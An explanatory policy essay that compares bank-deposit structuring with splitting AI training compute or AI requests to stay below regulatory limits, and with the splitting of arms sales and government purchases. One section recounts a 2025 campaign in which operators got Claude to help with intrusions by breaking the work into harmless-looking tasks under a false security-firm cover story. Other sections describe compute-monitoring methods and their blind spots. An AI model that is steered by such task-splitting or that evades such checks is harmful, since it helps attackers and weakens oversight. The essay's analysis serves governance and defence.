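In 2016 the IRS wrote to people who had lost money in structuring cases during the five years before its policy change. It sent more than 1,800 letters about 691 cases and received 464 petitions. In *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation, Internal Revenue Service* (2018), Fort told Congress that the IRS had granted 174 of the 208 petitions it could decide alone and returned about $9.9 million.

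The Justice Department had the final say on the other 256 petitions because those cases had gone to court. The IRS recommended granting 194 of them, but the department did not always agree. Juris (2018) reported in *Panel Grills DOJ Official On Seizures In Structuring Cases* that members of Congress asked a department official why it had denied requests.

TIGTA had urged the IRS to return the money from the 231 cases without waiting for petitions, because owners once threatened with prosecution might not want to deal with the government again. The IRS kept the petition process. The letters also did not help people with convictions. In nine of the sampled cases, prosecutors had brought criminal charges against lawful businesses and their owners without evidence of any crime except structuring. The businesses included pharmacies, water parks, and coin and stamp dealers.

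The IRS made civil structuring seizures in 241 investigations in fiscal year 2012, 171 in 2014 and 22 in 2015, the first year under the new policy. The decline began before the policy changed but became much steeper afterward.

The Institute for Justice spent seven years trying to get the IRS's full forfeiture database and received it in 2022, after winning in court. The Institute's *Beyond Taxes* reports that structuring accounted for more than 25% of IRS seizures in 2012 but only 0.5% in 2019. Most of that fall came before Congress acted in July 2019, so the IRS's own policy probably contributed more to it than the law did. The Institute's analysis ends in 2019 and does not cover structuring seizures by other agencies.

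## Splitting AI training and AI requests to stay below a limit

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) borrow the idea of structuring from banking law. They use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering AI computing work to avoid regulation, and compare it to breaking up a large bank transaction. They focus on laws that apply only to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Like the $10,000 cash limit, that amount is public, so a developer can plan around it.

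People can also split up their requests to a finished model. The AI laws discussed below set no numerical limit on requests, but a spying campaign in 2025 showed that this kind of splitting already happens.

### Why the laws count computation

An AI model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train a model by running examples through it and adjusting the parameters to improve the results. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

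The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the European Union's AI Act and explain why it counts FLOP. The Commission did not think anyone could write a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose. Computation reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. For many large language models the estimate is:

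> C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Developers choose *P* and *D* before training starts, so they usually know in advance whether a model will exceed a limit.

The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. It also becomes less reliable over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, which is less than half the EU's limit. A developer could then stay below the limit without splitting anything. The AI Act lets the Commission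 change the limit to keep up, but the US Treasury has had similar power over the cash threshold since 1972 and has never used it.

### How the EU adds up training

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit or learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

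This total covers the model's whole lifetime, including any further training that the provider does, or has someone else do on its behalf, after release. A bank starts a new cash total every business day, but an AI developer can't reset a model's total by pausing training for a year.

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, with some exceptions:

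| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters | Tests of the model's abilities or safety |
| Generating artificial training data that stays private, including data the developer discards | Generating artificial training data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model that the developer uses to teach this one |
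| | Experiments that help only because people learn from them |

The exception for parent models concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, usually larger one. A developer could use a lot of computation to train a large model, keep it private, and use its output to train a smaller model whose own total stays below 10²⁵. The developer would have to count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its total. This power supplements the fixed limit much as SARs supplement CTRs.

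A different rule applies when an unrelated company modifies a model. As a rough guide, that company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The finished model has taken 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the limit of 10²⁵. Yet the first company stayed below the limit and the second added less than a third, so probably neither has to notify the Commission. But if the second company was working on behalf of the first, all the computation counts towards the first company's total. The American cash rule treats couriers in the same way, by adding up deposits made "by or on behalf of" one person.

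The Commission also accepts estimates that may be wrong by up to 30%. A developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. A bank has no such leeway, because a teller can count cash exactly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing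 training into stages.

New York's RAISE Act also originally used a spending threshold. It would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train advanced models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Because the test added up spending across a developer's models, splitting the same spending among several models would not have put the developer below the threshold.

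New York dropped the test before the law took effect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law also lost a provision on distillation and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The changes make it easier for companies to comply with both laws but remove two protections against splitting. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

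The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so several companies that agreed to divide a training run among themselves could count as one developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the bill counts the revenue of companies under common control toward that threshold. FinCEN, by contrast, tells banks to presume that companies with the same owner are separate.

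The bill is less clear about work by unrelated companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and a second company then adds 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the model's total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit. The bill defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the limit, but the second company supplied only about 2% of the total. It is probably not a frontier developer under this definition, though a regulator could argue that the original training run counts toward its total.

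### Know-your-customer checks for rented computing

These laws largely depend on developers to report on themselves. Banking law instead requires the bank to report, and the bank has less reason to hide what its customer is doing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the US government would make cloud companies verify who their largest customers are. Most developers rent chips from these companies because running their own data centres costs too much.

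The proposal takes most of its parts from banking. A cloud company would identify the customer and its real owners, ask what the computing was for, watch for changes and keep records. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the government. Egan and Heim also wanted an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for national anti-money-laundering rules.

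Egan and Heim also drew on banking's failures. Regulators hardly enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Other banks then filed many more reports, and their customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim therefore recommended serious penalties for deliberate violations and suggested rewards for whistleblowers. They dated the structuring offence to 2001, fifteen years too late, but their proposal does not depend on the date.

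Cloud companies have one advantage over banks. They bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total computation without reading its data or code. Egan and Heim suggested warning customers when they reached 50% and 80% of the limit, and cutting off access for those who reached it without completing the identity check.

Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the limit or far above it. If so, a customer who stopped at 90% of the limit would stand out much more than a shop that deposits $9,000. But this pattern assumes that customers have no reason to avoid the limit. Once a check applies, customers who want to avoid it can spread their work among several accounts or companies and look like small customers everywhere.

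The amount of computation a developer rents also overstates the amount needed to train its model. Egan and Heim estimate that developers may use two to four times as much computation as the training itself requires, because they revise the model as they go. A developer whose model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train might therefore have rented as much as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cloud company that counted all of it would find that customer over a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, although the model was well below it.

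Cloud companies would have to compare records to catch customers who divide their work among several providers. Competition law may restrict this, although American regulators have said companies may share information about cybersecurity threats. Egan and Heim also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

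The US government began to adopt part of the idea. To combat cyberattacks, a 2021 executive order had told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with such attacks. The reporting requirement rested on a second order, from October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

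### Adding up a customer's computing jobs

Seferis and Fist describe how cloud companies could detect a training run that a customer has split up. The customer might run the parts one after another, run them at the same time in different places, or disguise the work as something else. The proposed method first classifies each computing job separately, then adds together jobs that may belong to the same training run.

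In the first stage, the cloud company measures the job's total computation, its speed in operations per second, and its bandwidth, the rate at which the machines exchange data. Training a large model usually needs a lot of all three, because thousands of chips work together and constantly share their results.

| What the company finds | Classification |
|---|---|
| The customer says the job is training, or all three measures are above set levels | Training |
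| One or two measures are above those levels | Potentially training |
| No measure is above its level | Not training |

The level for total computation has to be far below the legal limit, or the first stage would miss the pieces of a split run. Seferis and Fist suggest a level of 10²⁴ FLOP where the legal limit is 10²⁶. If a customer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 200 equal jobs, each takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still below the suggested level. The company nevertheless classifies a job as potential training if its speed or bandwidth is high.

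In the second stage, the company takes all of the customer's possible training jobs and looks at every period between the start of the first and the end of the last. For each period, it makes three calculations:

1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It adds up combinations of the two.

It then applies this test to each total:

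> Inspect if ΣC ≥ L or ΣC / t ≥ R

Here *ΣC* is the combined computation, *L* is the legal limit, *t* is the time the jobs took together and *R* is a limit on speed. Because the company checks every period, a customer can't exploit a boundary between two fixed windows the way a depositor can under Canada's cash rule.

The speed limit is meant to catch a customer before the total reaches *L*. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that a customer below it would need at least three or four years to train a leading model. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, the limit *R* is about 10¹⁸ operations per second. They call the result "effectively safe" because the rest of the field would have advanced by the time the slow developer finished.

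That conclusion seems too optimistic, since an outdated model may still be able to help design a weapon. In *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that models less advanced than the leading ones might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

The method is more convincing against disguise. A customer can add fake activity to make a training job look like a weather simulation, but the job will still exceed the set levels because the fake activity can't reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that the training needs.

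Seferis and Fist accept that the software will flag many innocent jobs. They think this is tolerable because few companies can afford to train leading models, and a flag leads only to an inspection. A customer could explain the work before losing anything, unlike the shop owners whose accounts the IRS emptied. But large companies also use enormous amounts of computation to run finished models, and Egan and Heim warn that cloud companies can't always distinguish this from training, so inspectors might spend much of their time on customers who weren't training models.

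### What the method assumes

Seferis and Fist list five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can handle the training of a leading model.
- Those companies can record the necessary measurements without seeing customers' data or code.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs and the customers behind them to each other or to a central body.
- Customers want to finish training within about 18 months.

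The fourth assumption matters most for a customer who uses several cloud companies. Without shared reports, each company would see only its own part of the work, just as each bank sees only its own deposits. Seferis and Fist say this reporting only partly exists. Companies already collect most of the information, so the main obstacle is getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate.

The method also covers only rented computing. A developer with its own data centres would have to monitor itself, as U.S. Bank did when it capped its alerts. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies should keep the same records on their own computing, but left the details for further research.

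Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible, but they have not tested the method in the field. The Aurora project used artificial payment records, but its team could still count how many launderers each method found. No such count exists for compute structuring, and Seferis and Fist say that public records of cloud jobs do not resemble the training of leading models. Nobody yet knows how many split runs the method would catch or how many innocent customers it would flag.

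Seferis and Fist also concede that the software would miss parts of a model that could train almost independently, because it links simultaneous jobs through the data they exchange. The problem would be worse if each part could also be small. Researchers had achieved something like this only with models far smaller than the leading ones, but Seferis and Fist recommend that governments watch for progress, which they think might make checks built into the chips necessary.

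*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could train models above existing legal limits by spreading the work across hardware that no current or proposed rule would require it to register. Rahman recommends a registry that tracks chips and verifies their location, rewards for whistleblowers, registration rules based on memory as well as processing power, and short-notice inspections. Investigators could also look for unexplained hardware purchases, as they do in financial cases.

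These remedies don't depend on recognising a training run from its computing pattern. Whistleblowing should also work better as a developer spreads its hardware more widely, because more people have to install and maintain it, and any of them could report it. Judge Posner similarly observed in *Davenport* that more cash deposits leave a longer paper trail.

### Splitting requests to a finished model

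Limits on training do not stop people from misusing a model that its developer trained and released lawfully. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions.

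Claude's training should have made it refuse to help. The operators got around this by dividing the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless and hiding what the tasks were for. They also told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Each task looked harmless, but the operators kept going long enough for the overall activity to attract attention. The company spent about ten days investigating the campaign's extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later said it had expanded its detection systems.

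Most of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked. But Anthropic also made the embarrassing admission that the operators had broken into some of their targets before it stopped them. The detection resembled a bank's suspicious activity report more than a currency transaction report, because it was prompted by a suspicious pattern and no total had passed a limit.

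Requests have no common unit, but a provider can still add up the evidence they give about a user. In an example with invented numbers, one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each request in a series is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If each request is separate evidence, then:

> Odds of an attacker after *n* requests = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ

After one request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 1 in 5,000, so no sensible provider would block the account. After 14 requests the chance is about 62%, and after 20 it is about 99%. If the attacker sends those 14 requests from 14 accounts, the chance for each account stays at about 1 in 5,000 unless the provider can link them. Identity checks would help here for the same reason they help with rented computing.

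The calculation is too optimistic about cases like Anthropic's because honest security testers make many of the same requests as attackers. Twenty such requests may show only that the user does security work. To tell a tester from an attacker, the provider needs a fact from outside the conversation, such as whether the target has hired the user. Asking for proof would have directly challenged the operators' cover story, although a state could set up a company to supply that proof.

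The bill amending New York's law makes developers report certain critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines partly as more than $1 billion in damage from a "single incident". Its definitions do not say when several attacks count as one incident. If a campaign caused $40 million in damage at each of 30 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the limit. For cyberattacks, the definition also requires that the AI acted without meaningful human oversight or intervention. The campaign Anthropic described might have fallen outside that definition, however much damage it had done, because people made the important decisions.

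## Officials who split actions to avoid approval

Banks have often failed to report customers who split deposits, but they do not take orders from those customers. In a government AGI project, the official who splits a large action, the staff who keep the logs and the prosecutors who would bring a case may all answer to the same leader.

U.S. officials already face thresholds of this kind. The executive branch must notify Congress of arms sales above certain values, and federal agencies must follow stricter procedures for larger purchases.

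### When Congress must hear about an arms sale

A foreign government can buy American weapons from the US government or directly from a company, which then needs an export licence. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the need to notify Congress depends on the value of the sale, the kind of goods and the buyer. The campaign group Women for Weapons Trade Transparency's *Foreign Military Sales Under Congressional Notification Thresholds* (2024) lists the main limits:

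| Buyer | Major defense equipment | Other defense articles | Design and construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| All other countries | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million |

A country subject to the $14 million limit could buy about 70 Javelin anti-tank missiles at a time, at an average price of $200,000 each, without Congress being notified. The group wants Congress to abolish the limits so that every sale is reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *FMS TIGER Task Force Report* (2024), however, argues that Congress already has to review too many sales because it has not adjusted the limits for inflation in over two decades. The $14 million limit dates from 1981.

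Notification gives Congress 15 or 30 days to object, depending on the buyer. To stop a sale, it must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. Members have more influence at an earlier, informal stage, which sales below the limit skip. The State Department tells the relevant committees about a planned sale, and by long practice it generally does not proceed while a member has a "hold" on the sale.

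### Bomb parts for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

By 2019, members of Congress had placed holds on at least $3.8 billion of precision-guided weapons and related sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries were fighting in Yemen, where the United Nations estimated that their coalition's airstrikes had caused 10,852 civilian casualties between March 2015 and November 2018.

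The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers involving the two countries that fell below the limits, with an estimated total value of $11.2 billion. Some contained components of precision-guided weapons, similar to items in the larger sales that Congress was holding up. In 2018 and 2019 an under secretary told the Secretary of State that the department intended to approve more of these despite the holds.

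OIG did not find that anyone had divided a large sale to keep it below a notification limit. The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, far below the limits, so most were probably ordinary orders. The transfers could still include a few dozen orders of $13 million each. To find them, an investigator would have to group the transfers by buyer, item and date, but the public version of the review gives only totals.

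The department acknowledged approving the transfers but said it had done nothing wrong. It said it had no practice or precedent of matching its approvals to "informal, non-binding" holds, and that the law allowed it to approve sales below the limits. OIG also noted that the law did not require notification. But if the department can keep approving components in small orders, a hold on a large sale of the same components does not stop the buyer from getting them.

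The department could also avoid congressional review of the large sales by certifying an emergency. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified that threats from Iran had created one, which waived review for 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had holds on 15 of them. Congress passed three bills to block the transfers, President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. OIG concluded that Pompeo had followed the Act's procedure, but it did not judge whether there was an emergency, which the Act does not define.

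OIG depended on the officials it was reviewing. President Trump removed the inspector general, Steve Linick, before OIG had finished the review. Pompeo denied engineering the removal because of Linick's investigations, according to Axios' *IG report* (2020). Linick's acting replacement stayed out of the review, and a deputy completed it. Pompeo sent OIG a written statement instead of giving an interview.

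The department then chose what to redact from OIG's findings about it, which a bank that misses suspicious deposits cannot do with FinCEN's findings. It withheld significant parts of a classified annex even from Congress, citing executive privilege, and OIG said it had no power to overrule this. CNN (2020), which saw an uncensored copy of the main report, found that the department had removed references to how much of the emergency weaponry had been transferred.

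### A hundred sales to Israel

During the war in Gaza, the Biden administration processed 100 military sales to Israel without public debate because each was below the threshold for notifying Congress, according to The Day's *U.S. floods Israel with arms despite mounting alarm over war's conduct*. It had made only two other approved sales public since the war began, $106 million of tank ammunition and $147.5 million of components for artillery shells, and had used its emergency power to bypass Congress on both.

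In *The Biden Administration Cannot Avoid Scrutiny of Arms to Israel*, Tolany responded to reports that the administration had divided massive transfers into these smaller ones to escape review. Tolany, who directs a programme monitoring American military aid at the Center for International Policy, called this "an extremely troubling way to avoid transparency". This alleges a purpose that the number of sales doesn't prove, since a country at war places many orders and Israel's limits are among the higher ones. Under the approach in *MacPherson*, a jury might infer a purpose to evade from the pattern alone, but it would need the executive branch's records of what was in each sale and when Israel asked for it.

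The public may have to wait to learn about sales, even those above the limits. The Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, published a notice in February 2026 about an export to Israel worth $100 million or more. The letter notifying Congress was dated 2 July 2025, more than six months earlier.

### The missiles in packages of 28

The best evidence of officials planning to split arms sales comes from the Iran-Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly arranged for Iran to receive American weapons, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Officials diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The first weapons came from Israel's stocks, and Israel wanted to buy replacements from the United States.

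On 17 November 1985 Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, told his aide Oliver North to solve the replacement problem. North's notes record an instruction "to keep orders under $14 M" each, according to the congressional report *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987).

Two days later McFarlane asked Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger for 500 Hawk anti-aircraft missiles. Weinberger's staff looked into the law, and Weinberger wrote in a diary that the sale required notification and that breaking it into packages of 28 missiles, to keep each below $14 million, would be "a clear violation". Splitting the 500 missiles this way would have taken 18 packages. The Independent Counsel's *Part VIII Officers of the Department of Defense* recounts that Weinberger passed the objection to McFarlane, who gave a non-committal answer. The next day McFarlane told Weinberger that President Reagan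 had decided to send missiles through Israel anyway.

North proposed a larger exchange in December. In a memorandum, he noted that a single sale above $14.9 million would normally require notification, and he offered a cover story in which Israel needed new missiles because its old ones had been damaged in storage. Iran had already deposited $41 million. If the replacements had cost that much, staying below North's figure would have taken at least three orders. The congressional report describes the proposal as "structuring the transaction so as to evade Congressional reporting altogether", using a word, "structuring", that Congress had just written into banking law.

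These documents prove that officials intended to split the orders, but not that anyone placed the split orders. In January 1986 the administration found a simpler method. Reagan signed an order treating the sales as a covert operation, with weapons supplied directly from American stocks, and directed officials not to tell Congress.

### What happened to the officials

A presidential commission thought officials might have broken four laws, of which only the Arms Export Control Act carried criminal penalties. The maximum for each violation of that act was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Suggests Four Possible Law Violations*. The basic structuring offence carries a maximum of five years in prison, half as long.

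Attorney General Edwin Meese, who had supported the arms sales in January 1986, was the first official to investigate. The Independent Counsel's *Edwin Meese III* concludes that he acted as a "counselor" and "friend" to Reagan, not as the country's chief law enforcement officer. Meese interviewed senior officials alone without taking notes, while others altered or destroyed documents. On 24 November 1986 he told a meeting of Reagan's advisers that Reagan had not known about the Hawk shipment a year earlier. Several people in the room, including Reagan, knew this was false, but nobody corrected him.

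Meese did then ask for an outside prosecutor, and a panel of judges appointed Lawrence Walsh as Independent Counsel. Walsh obtained convictions, but none was for evading the duty to notify Congress. Most of the charges against officials concerned lying, obstruction and destroying records. The Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* describes how the executive branch could still weaken the cases:

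- The Justice Department filed a brief supporting North's request to dismiss the main conspiracy charge, a step the trial judge called "unprecedented".
- The judge rejected the request, but the charge fell anyway because the Reagan administration refused to declassify information that North needed for a defence.
- In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned Weinberger, whom Walsh had charged with obstruction, perjury and false statements. Weinberger's lawyers had said they intended to call Bush as a witness.

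Bush also pardoned three CIA officials. Congress had given North and Rear Admiral John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, immunity for their testimony, and appeals courts reversed both men's convictions because of that immunity.

Reagan's own position shows how legal advice can protect a leader. The Independent Counsel's *President Reagan* concludes that Reagan chose not to notify Congress, but that his conduct fell well short of a crime that Walsh could successfully prosecute. ABC13's *Reagan, Bush not criminally liable in Iran-Contra affair* reports that one of Walsh's lawyers thought a case over notification would be difficult because Meese had told Reagan that another law could override the Arms Export Control Act. Unlike Ratzlaf, who could only plead ignorance of the law, a president can appoint the lawyer who says that an action is legal.

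The jury that convicted MacPherson had to infer a plan from his deposits, whereas officials in the arms case wrote down the limit and their plan to stay below it. The outcomes differed partly because nobody proved that the split orders went ahead. Another reason is that Walsh's investigators obtained some of their best evidence, including Weinberger's diary, only in 1991 and 1992, too late for most prosecutions.

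### Splitting a government purchase

*Part 13* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the federal government's purchasing rulebook, lets officials use simplified procedures for smaller contracts. The general limit is called the simplified acquisition threshold, and most commercial products have a higher limit of $9 million. The regulation forbids officials to "break down requirements" that exceed a limit into several smaller purchases "merely to" use the simplified procedures.

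The old rule also covered the micro-purchase threshold, a lower limit for very small purchases. The corresponding clause in the 2025 rewrite mentions only the simplified acquisition threshold, according to *FAR Part 13 Crosswalk*, a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Suppose an office needs $12 million of commercial computers and places two orders of $6 million each. The rule applies to the whole "requirement", meaning everything the office needed, so the total is $12 million even if the orders go to different suppliers in different months. This avoids the gaps in the cash rule and resembles Judge Posner's approach in *Davenport*. The word "merely" means that an office may still order twice if it has another reason, such as a lack of storage space.

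An auditor can look for splits much as a bank's monitoring software does, by adding up one buyer's orders from each supplier over a few weeks. The auditor also has evidence that a bank usually lacks, because the office's original request and budget may show that it wanted all $12 million of computers from the start. If the official used several suppliers, those documents would reveal more than the pattern of orders.

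Suppliers may also notice a split. Under the old simplified procedures, an official could often satisfy the duty to seek competition by asking local firms. A firm elsewhere that expected to compete for a $12 million contract has a reason to complain if the office quietly places two orders with its rival. But splitting can also remove a means of detection. Among the laws the old text listed as not applying to contracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold were those that let the government examine a contractor's books.

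Unlike the structuring law, the anti-splitting clause names no penalty, so the agency has to decide what to do about an official who breaks it. Superiors who wanted the computers quickly may not be eager to punish the official who got them.

### Which parts need someone independent

The three systems differ most in who can see the split and who has a reason to object to it:

| | Cash deposits | Arms sales | Government purchases |
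|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The bank | The departments that approve and arrange the sales | The buying agency, and each supplier for its own orders |
| Who has a reason to object | The bank, which risks a fine if it stays silent | Members of Congress, if they find out | Suppliers that lost a chance to compete |
| Who acts against the person responsible | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors, who serve the same president | The agency |

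An agency can apply an aggregation rule to itself, since the rule requires only arithmetic. Someone at the State Department could have sorted the 4,221 transfers by buyer and item in an afternoon. But a total is of little use to Congress if only the officials who want the sale see it. The currency transaction report (CTR) works because the bank sends it to the Treasury and the customer cannot retract it.

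Suspicion reports depend even more on an independent reporter. A SAR is kept secret from its suspect to protect the investigation, but an official who suspects a superior of splitting an action and reports it through the usual chain of command may be telling the suspect or an ally. In December 1985 a Pentagon official, Glenn Rudd, wrote a paper concluding that no sale to Iran under the Arms Export Control Act could avoid notification. Rudd's superior, Richard Armitage, told him to destroy the drafts and kept the only copy in an office safe, which protected the operation from Congress.

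The criminal offence depends on an independent prosecutor, and Walsh's experience suggests that having judges appoint the prosecutor is not enough. Walsh could charge executive branch officials, but the executive branch still controlled classified evidence, and the president could pardon the defendants. Changing the intent standard would not have solved either problem.

A ban on splitting can help even without a prosecutor to enforce it, because officials may object before the action happens. Weinberger and the Pentagon's experts on arms sales recognised the problem within days and said so. They could not stop the president, but they made him look for another legal route, and Weinberger's diary later became evidence. An approval rule with a broad emergency exception would lose even this benefit, because a leader could declare an emergency instead of splitting the action.

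Rudd's paper, "Possibility for Leaks", warned that the government could not keep the sales secret from the bureaucrats, diplomats, manufacturers and dealers who worked on arms transfers. A Lebanese publication revealed the sales in November 1986. Nicaraguan soldiers had already exposed the Contra operation by shooting down a supply plane and capturing a crew member. If AI systems had done the paperwork, found the missiles and arranged the flights, far fewer people would have known enough to object or talk.

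## Designing an AGI approval rule that counts actions together

If AI systems replace the staff who might object to splitting up an action to avoid approval, an approval rule has to rely on logs of what the systems did and a way to count the logged actions together.

Forethought has proposed parts of such a rule. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons would need approval from several people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones. Research that uses a lot of computation would need more sign-offs than small projects. Forethought also warns that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so it wants AI projects to compare patterns of activity with each user's official duties. These proposals don't specify which sessions to count together or what total is too large. The invented aggregation rule below uses parts of financial law to define both.

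### Twelve tasks for twelve telephone companies

Suppose a government's AGI project lets officials assign work to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. Officials need outside approval for more than 10,000 agent-hours of work on computer systems that the project doesn't own.

A senior official wants to find weaknesses in the networks of the country's twelve telephone companies. Anyone with all twelve results could cut off communications nationwide. Searching each company's network takes 900 agent-hours, or 10,800 in all, so the official splits the work into one task per company and has three subordinates request four tasks each. They start one task a day from 25 June to 6 July, so six start in each month.

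| What the rule adds together | Largest total | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because each task stands alone | 900 | No |
| Each requester's tasks | 3,600 | No |
| All the tasks in a calendar month | 5,400 | No |
| All tasks with the same purpose in any 30 days | 10,800 | Yes |

The last rule needs both of its features. A 30-day total for each requester would still reach only 3,600, and a calendar-month total for the shared purpose would still reach only 5,400. If *T* is the number of agent-hours that officials have already started for one purpose in the past 30 days, and *h* is the size of the next task, then:

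> Hold the next task if T + h > 10,000.

The first eleven tasks total 9,900 agent-hours, so the software holds only the twelfth. By then the official may already have results for eleven companies.

One remedy is to warn the approvers early, at the 50% and 80% marks that Egan and Heim suggested for cloud customers. The sixth task would trigger the first warning on 30 June, and the ninth would trigger the second on 3 July. Another remedy is to make officials declare the whole plan at the start, just as the federal purchasing rule applies to everything an office needs. An official could lie about the plan, but a prosecutor could then cite the false statement as well as the pattern of requests.

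### The parts of the rule

| Part | Financial model | In the example | Origin of the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to count | Dollars in cash | Agent-hours on outside systems | Invented |
| Whose work to add | The EU's linked transactions | Everyone working for one purpose | Invented |
| Period | The EU's rolling month | Any 30 days | Invented |
| Who must know | The casino rule on knowledge from records | The project, for anything its logs would reveal | Invented, but uses the logs Forethought wants |
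| What follows | A report that stops nothing | A hold until several people consent | Forethought |
| Who hears about it | The Treasury | The approvers and an independent body | Partly Forethought |

Measuring work in hours is the weakest part of the rule, because an hour of one agent's work can be worth far more than an hour of another's. Forethought expects that advanced systems could do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in one day, so somebody would have to reset the limit for each new model.

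Agent-hours also can't measure drones or the training of new models. Any formula for converting these into a single unit would be arbitrary, so the project should set a separate limit for each. An official could then stay slightly below every limit at once, and suspicion reports should be used to catch this. Some actions should need approval however small they are. For example, Forethought suggests that access to a model without safeguards could require several people's permission.

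Adding up work by purpose raises a different problem, because requesters describe their own purposes. The three subordinates could call each task a routine security test. An AGI project could look at who ordered a task, which systems it touched and who received the results, just as EU firms consider a payment's origin and destination. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026) gives an example from a related test. A lawyer's client who sells one property and buys another may be moving along a single property chain, which points to one continuing engagement.

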